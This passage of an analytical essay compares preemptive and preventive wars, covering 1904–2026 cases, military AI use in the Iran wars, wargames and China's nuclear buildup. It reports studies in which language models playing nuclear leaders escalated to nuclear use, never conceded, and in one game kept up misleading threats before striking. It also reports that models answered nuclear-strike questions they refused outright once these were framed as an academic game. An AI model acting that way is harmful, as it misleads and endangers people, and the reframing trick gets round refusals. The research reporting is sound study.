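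The two counts differ mainly because Reiter counted only preemptive wars, while Lindley counted preemptive and preventive wars together. The databases do not record how quickly each dispute escalated, so Lindley could not separate the two. The methods also differ, and only one of Reiter's three wars, the one in 1967, is among Lindley's 15 clear cases. The databases list Austria-Hungary as a revisionist attacker in 1914, which rules out the First World War. They treat the Korean War as a single war that North Korea began, so China's later attack is not counted separately. Lindley's rule also counts the American war in Vietnam as preemptive or preventive, though he admits that many analysts would hesitate to do so.

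Levy concluded that prevention has been far more common than preemption, and other lists also show more prevention, though by different margins. RAND names eight preventive wars among major powers since 1792, more than twice as many as all of Reiter's preemptive wars. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera ties nine major wars since 1756 to shifts in power and seven since 1740 to the advantage of moving first. The seven include wars that this advantage may have caused indirectly, for instance by leading governments to hide their strength and grievances, which makes it easier for rivals to misjudge them. He agrees that mutual fear of surprise attack rarely starts a war. He thinks large advantages from moving first are also rare, but that leaders often imagine them.

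All of these lists leave out the crises that ended peacefully. The databases that Lindley used contain about 2,300 disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, or about 29 for every major war. Without comparing those disputes, we can't tell which kind of state is more likely to strike when it has the chance. Suppose leading states had a good opportunity to strike first in 100 crises and took it in 5, while weaker states had one in 20 crises and took it in 3. A list of wars would show more attacks by leading states, although weaker states were three times as likely to strike when they could.

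### Weaker attackers: Japan and China

Japan twice attacked a larger power because it expected its own position to worsen. In February 1904, Japanese warships attacked the Russian fleet by surprise at Port Arthur, on the coast of Manchuria. Russia had far more people and a much larger army, but most of that army was in Europe, and the railway that would bring it east was not quite finished. Japan also had a modern navy close to the fighting. It was therefore weaker overall but not where and when it attacked, and it won the war in 1905. Japan's leaders had little reason to expect a Russian attack that month, but they feared what Russia could do in Korea and Manchuria once the railway was complete.

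In 1941 Japan faced worse odds. The United States had begun a huge shipbuilding program the year before, and Japanese naval planners estimated that their fleet would fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's strength to about 30 percent by 1944. The American oil embargo then left Japan months instead of years to decide. The prospect of surprise at Pearl Harbor made a preventive war look feasible to a government that already wanted to fight before its position got worse. A first-strike advantage can therefore encourage war even when nobody expects the other side to attack.

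China's attack in Korea is a better example of a weaker state striking a leading one out of fear. In the fall of 1950, American-led forces were advancing toward the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China. China had no nuclear weapons, and its army had little modern equipment. Its leaders worried that the Americans would not stop at the river, so they secretly sent a large army into Korea. It marched at night, hid during the day and surprised the advancing troops. President Truman did not intend to invade China, so the Chinese leaders may have preempted an attack that he was not planning. But they also had other reasons to fight, such as saving the allied government in North Korea, and historians disagree about how much each reason mattered.

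China's success depended on American reconnaissance failing to detect its army. An army that size would have more trouble hiding from drones and satellites today. Japan's fleet in 1941 also had to cross an ocean unseen. Intelligent surveillance could make large surprise attacks by weaker states harder, though it would do less to stop an attack by a few trucks carrying drones.

### July 1914: a fear that came late

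Reiter lists the First World War as a preemptive war, and RAND lists it as a preventive one. German planners expected to fight France and Russia together. They thought they had to mobilize faster than Russia, defeat France quickly and then send the army east, so every day that Russia mobilized while Germany waited seemed to threaten the whole plan.

This fear can explain only part of the war, given the timing of the crisis. A Serb nationalist killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on June 28, 1914, but Austria-Hungary did not declare war on Serbia until July 28. Russia ordered general mobilization two days later, and Germany declared war on Russia on August 1. Each side's fear of moving too late shaped the last few days, after governments had already made the decisions that brought them close to war. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the powers' commitments to their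 allies mattered more than pressure to move first.

This preventive motive does not explain why Germany's leaders waited until 1914, since they had feared for years that Russia would overtake them. Richard Ned Lebow, another political scientist, argued that the same reasoning should have led them to attack Russia much earlier, and thought that domestic pressures and concern for Germany's reputation had held them back.

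Most European armies also wrongly believed that technology favored the attacker. Machine guns and barbed wire had made attacks much deadlier for the attacking side, so the first-strike advantage the generals feared was largely imaginary.

### Israel in 1967 and 1973

Israel's attack in June 1967 is the textbook case of preemption. Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed a strait to Israeli ships. Egypt, Syria and Jordan together had more soldiers, tanks and aircraft than Israel, but Israel had better-trained pilots and a carefully rehearsed plan to bomb Egypt's airfields. It destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in a single morning.

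American intelligence analysts had predicted that Israel would win quickly whoever attacked first. If they were right, striking first saved Israeli lives but did not decide who won. RAND treats saving lives and winning the war as reasons to preempt. Israel had also called up a large part of its workforce as reserve soldiers and could not keep them mobilized for long. A state in this position may attack even if it isn't sure that the enemy is about to.

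In October 1973, Israel had some hours' warning of an Egyptian and Syrian attack. Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected a preemptive air strike because she feared losing American support. RAND uses the decision as an example of political consequences outweighing a considerable military advantage. Israel survived, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died, compared with fewer than 1,000 in 1967. The two wars differed in many other ways, including how well the Arab armies had prepared, so waiting does not explain the whole difference in deaths. Reiter's count includes the 1967 attack but not the 1973 decision to hold back, although a government deciding whether to strike first could learn as much from either.

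Israel also started three of Lindley's 15 clear cases, in 1956, 1967 and 1982. RAND expects Israel to be more willing than the United States to strike first because it is small and has little territory to retreat into. A good deal of the evidence about preemption therefore concerns one unusual country, which took part in both recent attacks on Iran.

### June 2025: Russian bombers and Iranian nuclear sites

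On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used small drones hidden in trucks to attack several Russian bomber bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front. President Volodymyr Zelensky put the number of drones at 117. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 had been hit and about 10 of those destroyed.

Ukraine's raid was an example of what RAND calls *operational preemption*, an action inside an existing war that weakens the enemy before it can attack, move or disperse its forces. Russia was using its bombers to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine did not have to guess whether they would attack. Ukraine had already faced most of the political consequences of fighting Russia, and nobody could blame it for starting the war. The raid is therefore good evidence of what a weaker state can gain from surprise, but little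 evidence of whether such a state would use surprise to begin a war.

Russia answered with large missile and drone attacks over the following days, which its defense ministry described as retaliation. Because Russia was already bombing Ukraine, it is hard to tell how many of these attacks would have happened anyway. Although the bombers were part of its nuclear forces, Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so losing some bombers did not threaten its second-strike capability. A state with only a few vulnerable launchers might react differently to a similar raid.

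Israel attacked Iran on June 13, less than two weeks later. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. His defense minister called the attack preemptive, but the danger Netanyahu described would make it preventive in the usual sense, since Iran had no nuclear weapon to use.

Iran's nuclear program had advanced, but a nuclear attack was not imminent. According to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026), Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week but would probably have needed up to six months to build warheads. The association found no evidence that Iran was building them. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had been due to visit an enrichment site at Esfahan on the day Israel attacked.

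The United States joined the attack on June 22 by bombing three nuclear sites. The U.S. Mission to the United Nations (2025) defended this as collective self-defense and said the aim was to neutralize the threat that Iran's nuclear program posed to Israel and to international peace. Iran fired an estimated 500 missiles at Israel in reply. Israel and its partners intercepted most of them, and a ceasefire ended the war after 12 days. Israel had also struck Iran's missile launchers, depots and factories, which reduced Iran's ability to retaliate in a future war.

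### February 2026: Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, in a joint campaign that the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader (D'Alessandra, 2026). American officials gave several reasons for the attack that imply different motives.

The official letters mostly describe a continuing danger. The White House (2026) told Congress that the threat from Iran had become "untenable" despite repeated attempts at diplomacy. In the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz called the campaign the latest stage of an existing armed conflict. He wrote that Iran had greatly expanded missile production since June 2025 to shield its efforts to rebuild its nuclear program. He also argued that any judgment of whether the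 threat was imminent had to consider Iran's conduct over decades. On that reading, a hostile government poses an imminent threat in any year, so imminence no longer distinguishes preemption from prevention.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio made an argument much closer to preemption. He said the United States knew Israel was about to attack, expected Iran to respond by attacking American forces, and would have suffered more casualties if it had waited (Reuters, 2026). He also said that Iran had delegated launch orders to field commanders, which made retaliation "automatic" (KVNU, 2026). If his account is accurate, an arrangement meant to guarantee retaliation gave an American official a reason to strike first.

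Just Security's international-law analysis *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) identifies two problems with Rubio's argument. First, it depends on two predictions, that Israel would attack and that Iran would then attack Americans. If each had been 80 percent likely, the chance of both would have been only 64 percent. The second, more serious problem is that the United States could have tried to stop the Israeli attack instead of preempting the response to it, since it had planned the campaign with Israel for months and was Israel's main arms supplier. Trump contradicted Rubio's account within hours.

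In RAND's terms, Rubio described operational preemption. Once the two governments had chosen war, they had good reason to hit Iran's missiles before Iran could use them, but this doesn't explain why they chose war. Their targets and aims give a better indication. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which defends the American legal case, lists destroying Iran's missile production among the campaign's objectives. Destroying factories protects against attacks in later months and years, not against an immediate one.

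Other evidence suggests that Iran was not about to attack. The American Israelite's *Rubio* quotes Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who had seen no evidence that Iran was about to strike the United States first. The Arms Control Association reported that the damage of June 2025 had lengthened the time Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon. Negotiators had met in Geneva on February 26 and planned further technical talks for the following week. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said that a deal was within reach, though Trump was unhappy with Iran's position. The attack looks mainly preventive, though there was a preemptive argument for its timing.

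Leaders have a reason to call such attacks preemptive, because international law may permit a strike against an imminent attack but usually forbids one against a more distant threat. Israel's defense minister again used the word "pre-emptive" in 2026. Official statements therefore help show what governments want others to believe, but we need evidence about their plans, targets and intelligence to work out their motives. Much of that evidence stays secret for decades, so any classification of the 2026 war may change.

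### How Iran answered

Iran did not fire first in either war, although it had strong reasons to fear for its missiles after June 2025 and the United States had moved more forces into the region before February 2026. This is evidence against the idea that a vulnerable weaker state will quickly strike first for fear of losing its weapons. But Iran is only one country, it was still negotiating when the attack came, and its leaders may have misjudged how close the attack was.

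Iran retaliated widely once the 2026 war began. On the first day, it told the United Nations that all American and Israeli assets in the region were legitimate targets (Deccan Herald, *All US, Israeli assets in region are legitimate military targets*, 2026). By March 10, American commanders reported that Iran's drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and its ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). The strikes might have destroyed launchers, or Iran might have been saving its missiles. Iran could still fire as many as 15 missiles at Israel on some days of the war (Ynet, *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open*).

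Iran also restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. This let it hurt its enemies without having to win in the air. A ceasefire took effect in April, but fighting around the strait continued. In late June, American forces hit ten Iranian military targets and Iran struck American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain, according to Kurdistan24's *US, Iran Agree to Halt Attacks, Resume Talks*. By late August, the United States was shifting from air strikes to sanctions while its navy blockaded Iran, according to Axios' *Rubio tells allies U.S. shifting from strikes to sanctions on Iran* (2026). American officials said the United States had taken control of the strait.

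The first strike gave the attackers a large military advantage but did not produce a quick settlement. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) describes two major diplomatic efforts since February that paused the fighting without a lasting agreement. In Fearon's terms, the attackers improved their odds in the air, but Iran could still raise the cost of the war. A leading state that judged a first strike only by how many launchers it destroyed would underestimate that cost.

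### What officials have confirmed about AI

American commanders have confirmed that they used AI in the 2026 war, but mainly to process information. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools sifted large amounts of data within seconds and shortened work that used to take hours or days. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. Cooper did not name the systems or confirm reports, noted by DefenseScoop, that American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anthropic's Claude model. In April he repeated that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala (2026).

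These statements do not show how carefully people reviewed the targets. A person in the loop may study the evidence before approving a target or approve a long list in a few minutes. Cooper did not say how many of the targets software had suggested, how often officers rejected its suggestions, or how many suggestions were wrong.

The United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack, which Cooper called nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By March 11 the total was more than 5,500, an average of a little over 400 a day after the first day. AI might have helped produce that pace, but the two governments had also spent months planning, had fought Iran the year before and had damaged its defenses. American forces also had better satellites and more precise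 weapons than in 2003. Planners can list fixed targets long before a war, so faster software may matter more later, when crews are trying to hit launchers that have just moved.

There is even less to measure in the 2025 cases. Unnamed Israeli officials told reporters that AI had helped analysts sort intelligence and choose targets in Iran, but Israel also relied on years of spying, drones its agents had smuggled into Iran, and a powerful air force. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in its June raid had continued on a planned route with the help of AI after losing their signal. Operators steered the drones when the link worked. Smuggling the trucks close to the bases took about a year and a half of preparation and probably mattered more to the surprise than the software did.

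Researchers would need to compare similar attacks with and without AI to isolate its effect, or at least see records of which targets analysts would have missed without it. No such comparison is public. Even a precise measure of AI's effect on the battlefield would not show whether it made leaders more willing to start the war. Neither Trump's letter to Congress nor Waltz's letter to the Security Council mentions AI. AI could still have influenced the decision, for example if faster targeting convinced Trump's advisers that they could destroy Iran's missiles before many Americans died. The intelligence briefings that would reveal this remain secret.

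## What simulated crises show

The record of wars omits most crises that ended peacefully and often lacks leaders' reasons for their decisions. Researchers who simulate a crisis can avoid both problems by putting many players in the same situation, changing one feature at a time and reading the players' own explanations. But the players' decisions don't put lives at risk, and the designers decide what counts as winning.

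### Language models as leaders of nuclear states

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear states. Newer versions have since replaced these models. Earlier studies used even older models in simpler games. In 2024, as Payne recounts, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

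Each of Payne's models played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state, Alpha, had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads but only 16 army divisions. Its rival, Beta, had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Payne described Alpha's leader as cautious and Beta's as unpredictable and willing to take risks.

Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Another 11 ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The last ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored the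 options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of 5 points ended the game. Nuclear moves had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating one to three steps further, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

Two of the seven scenarios set a rising power against a declining one, with Alpha rising in one and Beta in the other. Payne told the rising power that this was its moment, and the declining power that backing down would bring challenges around the world. These two scenarios and a test of loyalty to allies had no deadline. The other four ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory won. In one of these four, Payne told both sides that the enemy might launch a massive nuclear strike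 within hours and that whoever struck first would probably survive.

The deadlines largely reversed the results. The win counts in this table exclude games that models played against themselves, but the percentages include them.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games at or above the level of tactical nuclear use | Games at or above the level of threatening cities | Games with all-out nuclear war |
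|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for threatening more than it carried out. On turn 19, it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war.

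Payne suggests that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. A simpler explanation is that a player who is losing on the last turn risks nothing by using nuclear weapons, because the game ends before the opponent can respond. A government that expects to lose its launchers by morning also faces a deadline, but the war would continue after it. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. Some of these also threatened a state's survival, so we can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of higher stakes.

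No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. When a model escalated to tactical nuclear use or higher and the game continued, its opponent de-escalated in only four of 28 cases.

Payne gives the study's best-known figure, 95 percent, both as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals and as the share in which at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Both could be true, since each would mean 20 of the 21 games. But the count of tactical use includes every action scored 450 or higher, and two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats, so a game could count as nuclear use even if no weapon went off. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, and a model chose it deliberately in only one of them.

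### Did the stronger or the weaker side escalate first?

Payne does not report which side escalated first, but two details suggest that Alpha, the technological leader, used the nuclear options more. Accidents could happen only after nuclear moves, and 34 of the 46 accidents happened to Alpha. And Gemini was playing Alpha when it deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game in the first-strike scenario.

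Payne's games do not show that leading states are more tempted to attack. Payne made Alpha, the leading state, the aggressor in every game and instructed it to press for advantage. Alpha also had a reason to prefer nuclear weapons because Beta's army was much larger. Each model played both states, which helps separate a model's habits from its role, but not the effect of Alpha's technology from the effect of its instructions. Payne has published the full results, so other researchers could count who escalated first, but the count would not separate those two effects either.

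The evidence on rising and declining powers has the same problem. Payne finds strong support for the idea that rising powers take more risks, because aggressors escalated faster in those scenarios. But Alpha was the aggressor whether it was rising or declining. Payne also reports that the models reasoned about a closing window of opportunity in all of these games. In at least one, Claude cited its instructions as the source of the idea that the opportunity might not return.

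A temporary weakness may have mattered more than the balance of technology. In one game between two copies of Claude, Alpha had better technology and a larger nuclear arsenal than Beta but had almost lost by turn 5. The copy playing Alpha reasoned that it could not win a purely conventional contest, and two turns later it threatened Beta's cities and won. Its position resembled that of a weaker government that fires because it expects to fall anyway.

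### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) draws a clearer comparison from crises simulated with human players. The 580 players, many of them senior professionals in government, the military, business or universities, were divided into 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor took over a border region. In the second, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

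The researchers randomly gave some teams a way to hack the neighbor's nuclear command network and stop the neighbor from launching for an unknown length of time. They told others that the neighbor could do the same to them. Some teams had both the hacking tool and the weakness, and some had neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Hacked the neighbor's network in the second scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
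|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tool only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | About 30% (with the next row) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | About 30% (with the row above) | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The teams with only a hacking tool resemble a leading state, and those with only a weakness resemble a weaker one. The leading teams were more tempted to attack and the weaker teams held back, the opposite of what one would expect from use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Many players on the weaker teams said their weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons.

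The tool also encouraged other kinds of attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the neighbor's nuclear forces. Of these, 19 combined hacking with other attacks such as air strikes or special forces raids, and only four planned such attacks without hacking. Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. They had described the tool and the weakness in almost the same cautious words, but players tended to trust the tool and play down the weakness. About 30 percent of the teams without a tool included one in their plans, as the table shows.

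These results depend on the kind of weakness. The weaker teams knew that the neighbor could cut off their ability to launch, and some players doubted that their weapons would work at all. A state whose launchers work now but may soon be destroyed has more reason to fire. Nobody fired first in the game, but some weaker teams planned to delegate launch authority or automate retaliation, which could later cause an accidental nuclear war.

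Few teams used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 percent means roughly six teams. The researchers also deliberately made the hacking tool more powerful than a real one would probably be, to create a strong test. They think it would work that well only against a highly centralized command network with few backups. Schneider (2026) later developed this point into a theory in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, arguing that centralized networks are more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

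### Drones and autonomous weapons

Drones may make states readier to use force but less inclined to retaliate when they lose equipment. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this by asking national security professionals to respond after an enemy shot down an American military aircraft. The aircraft was a drone in some games and had a crew in others, with everything else the same. The games, and a later survey experiment with military officers, supported the prediction that losing a drone leads to a milder response. Lin-Greenberg argues that losing a drone angers leaders less than losing a crewed aircraft and gives them less reason to weaken the enemy's forces.

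Two real incidents fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is imperfect because a jet is also more expensive and embarrassing to lose. If the pattern holds, a leading state could send drones over a weaker state's forests with less risk that losing one would start a war. But Lin-Greenberg studied how states respond to a loss, not whether they strike first.

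In a wargame that RAND ran for a 2020 report, the loss of unmanned machines led to escalation. China faced the United States and Japan, and all sides had many autonomous systems. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American players. After the blockade failed, China used submarines against shipping and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed submarine, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

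RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation reports that China had left many decisions to machines while exposing people to danger, whereas the United States and Japan had mostly kept decisions with people and put machines at risk. Their approach carried less risk of escalation but let China set the pace. A state with older equipment could end up in China's position if it bought decision software before it could replace its crewed ships. But this is a hypothesis from one game, and different players might have ignored the lost cargo ship.

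*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the think tank CSIS, examined how uncertainty about a rival's AI affects decisions in a crisis. Its 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, represented a state whose nuclear-armed rival was threatening an ally. One group knew how much AI the rival used, and the other didn't. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But when the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the players who didn't know its AI capabilities chose a stronger conventional response.

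The game had only about 15 players in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in perceived nuclear risk. It also varied what players knew, not who was ahead. Its most useful result here is that ignorance of a rival's AI led experienced people to favor more force. That matters because a government that has fallen behind may also know less about what its rival can do.

### How much weight can these results bear?

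One objection is that a simulation's instructions can determine its outcome. Payne told players in the first-strike scenario that failing to act preemptively meant certain destruction, so a nuclear strike in that scenario is little evidence of whether a real government would believe such a warning. The scoring also rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that escalated further. If only one player launched an all-out nuclear attack, that player could win, because a large enough gain ended the game before the victim could retaliate. A second-strike capability therefore could not deter such an attack.

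Payne responds that the same instructions led to very different behavior. GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. Claude began one game in the first-strike scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions, because it doubted the intelligence about an enemy attack. This is a good defense of comparing models, but it doesn't make the overall rate of nuclear use in the games a forecast.

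Players, whether people or language models, also face none of the real consequences of war. The human teams' 9 percent rate of nuclear use in the harsher scenario is not directly comparable with the models' 95 percent, because the human teams had no score to maximize and no live opponent, and they wrote one plan for each scenario instead of playing up to 40 turns. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that models are more aggressive, because their models and experts faced the same kind of crisis. Payne adds that human restraint since 1945 may be partly due to luck, because we have seen only the crises that ended without nuclear use.

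The last objection is that leaders may never let AI make such decisions. Payne agrees that no one proposes it, but expects AI to influence choices of targets and assessments of an enemy's intentions. An AI adviser that never suggests a concession could affect the outcome of a crisis even if a person makes every decision. None of these games tested that, because the models acted alone and the people in CSIS's game only imagined their rival's software. The way an official phrases a question may also affect the advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine engaged with the same decision when it was presented as a move in an academic game.

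### Comparing leading and weaker states directly

A game comparing leading and weaker states would have to separate the factors that Payne combined in Alpha. Researchers would separately vary which side had the better technology, the larger forces, the role of aggressor and the cautious leader. They would also vary whether the weaker side's weapons could survive an attack, and let the victim of a strike retaliate before the game ended.

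The instructions should separate the motives for attacking as well. One group of players would learn that the rival was certain to stay peaceful, which isolates the predatory incentive. A second would learn that an attack was probably coming within hours, and a third that the rival would overtake them in five years but would not attack before then. If leading states struck more often only in the first group, greed would be the better explanation, while fear would be if weaker states struck more often only in the second. Researchers could also overstate the quality of some players' sensors to see how much overconfidence matters.

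Such a design needs many more games than Payne ran. With two options each for who leads in technology, who has more forces and whether retaliation survives, plus three possible motives, there are 24 versions, or 480 games at 20 per version. Even if the leading state had escalated first in 14 of 21 games, chance could explain the result, because a fair coin lands heads at least 14 times in 21 tosses about 9 percent of the time. Language models could play 480 games quickly, while Schneider and colleagues needed two years to collect 115 teams. Researchers could use models to find the versions where the sides behave most differently, then run those with human players.

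## How fear of a first strike drives arms races, and what could slow them

The players in these simulations kept the weapons they started with. Real governments have years between crises to change their arsenals, and they often do so with the last crisis in mind.

Suppose the island dispute ends without fighting. The leading state's analysts had lost track of several of the weaker state's launchers in the forest, so their government buys better drones and software. The weaker state's generals learn of this and build more launchers, dig tunnels to hide them and cut the time their crews need to fire. The leading state's analysts see that their rival has more missiles and can fire them sooner, conclude that it is preparing for war, and ask for more drones, so each government can sincerely describe its purchases as a response to the other's.

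In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Paul Bracken (2026) describes the leading state's half of this cycle. He compares tracking mobile targets to the phone apps that earn drivers a discount from American car insurers. An insurer can tell from a car's speed, stops and routes whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Software that learned the habits of launcher crews could similarly pick out decoys that did not drive like launchers. Bracken also thinks that no technical advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find a counter. If he is right, neither side can expect to end the cycle by getting ahead.

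### How many launchers are enough?

If the weaker state wants an average of 10 launchers to survive an attack, and the attacker has a probability p of destroying each one, the state needs 10/(1 − p) launchers.

| Attacker's chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers needed for 10 to survive on average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 95% | 200 |
| 99% | 1,000 |

If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises from 90 to 99 percent, the weaker state needs ten times as many launchers to expect the same number to survive. If decoys and camouflage bring that chance back down to 90 percent, 100 launchers are as good as 1,000 were at 99 percent. Against a very capable attacker, hiding launchers is therefore likely to be cheaper than building more, and it should alarm the rival less.

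A cautious planner would want more launchers than this. With 100 launchers and a 90 percent chance of losing each, the state has a 45 percent chance of ending up with fewer than 10. To be 95 percent sure of keeping 10, it needs about 155. Missile defenses raise the number needed. If 10 single-warhead missiles without decoys survived, on average fewer than one would get past the 44 existing American interceptors. For 10 to get through, about 30 would have to survive, which takes 300 launchers.

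The weaker state also has to guess how effective an attack would be. If its planners think the chance of losing each launcher could be anywhere from 90 to 99 percent, they may build 1,000 launchers to be safe. If the true figure is 90 percent, 100 would survive, ten times as many as they wanted. The leading state, which knows its own limits, would see an arsenal far larger than retaliation seems to require.

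### China's nuclear expansion

China's nuclear forces are the most important current case. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States, and now has about 620. Since 2020 China has also built some 320 silos for long-range missiles in three desert fields. Its arsenal is still much smaller than the American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads or the Russian one of about 4,400 (El Cronista, *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, 2026). The gap is wider for deployed warheads, those on missiles or ready for use at bomber bases. The United States and Russia each have roughly 1,800, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China has about 34, though that number may be rising (Choi, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament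 era ends*, 2026).

Some American officials and analysts call China's nuclear expansion a "strategic breakout". They think China wants parity with the United States, a way to coerce its neighbors, or the ability to fight a limited nuclear war. Zhang argues instead that Chinese leaders have always sized their force to threaten retaliation against the country they feared most, which after the border clashes of 1969 was the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building weapons and producing the plutonium and uranium for them. That force could barely reach the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016 they decided how large the new force would be. In Zhang's account, they worried mostly that American missile defenses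 and weapons aimed at China's nuclear forces would leave them unable to retaliate.

The halt in the 1980s is Zhang's best evidence, because a state that wanted parity would not have stopped so far short of it. But China was much poorer then and may have stopped partly to save money. The growth of its arsenal since 2019 can't settle the question, since both explanations predict it.

The pace of future growth may be more informative. The Pentagon's latest published report projects that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it found that production slowed in 2024. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025. To reach 1,000 by 2030, it would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that tracks nuclear forces, notes that the Pentagon last gave its projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035 in 2022. A slowdown could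 mean that China is approaching the force it thinks it needs, or that it has production problems. Zhang thinks plutonium and uranium supplies limit China less than analysts often assume.

The silos fit both readings. Satellites can find them easily, so they are a strange choice for a state that wants to hide its missiles, but they would force an attacker to use many weapons. Aiming two warheads at each of 320 silos would take 640, more than a third of what the United States has deployed, and an attacker that couldn't tell which silos were empty would have to hit them all. A Pentagon draft report that Reuters saw said the silos held more than 100 missiles, according to Avaz's *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa*. If SIPRI's count of deployed warheads is also right, many of those missiles have no warheads fitted. Silos also suit launch on warning, which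 the Pentagon thinks China is preparing for. An American planner therefore sees new missiles that could be launched within minutes, even if Chinese leaders built the silos because they feared an American strike.

Chinese officials say China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and has never joined an arms race, and they may mean it. In the calculation above, the minimum could be 20 launchers or 1,000, depending on what the enemy can destroy, so a state that keeps only the minimum can still double its arsenal when its enemy becomes able to destroy more.

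This does not show that AI caused the build-up. By Zhang's dating, Chinese leaders chose its scale a decade ago, in response to missile defenses and accurate weapons. AI-enabled tracking would matter more for China's truck-mounted missiles and submarines than for its silos. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the Pentagon thinks China has replaced the older missiles on its submarines with a longer-range type. But China tested the older type in July 2026, firing it more than 7,200 kilometers, far enough to reach Hawaii or Alaska from waters near China but not the rest of the United States. Longer-range missiles would let Chinese submarines stay closer to home, as Soviet submarines did.

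### The race in speed

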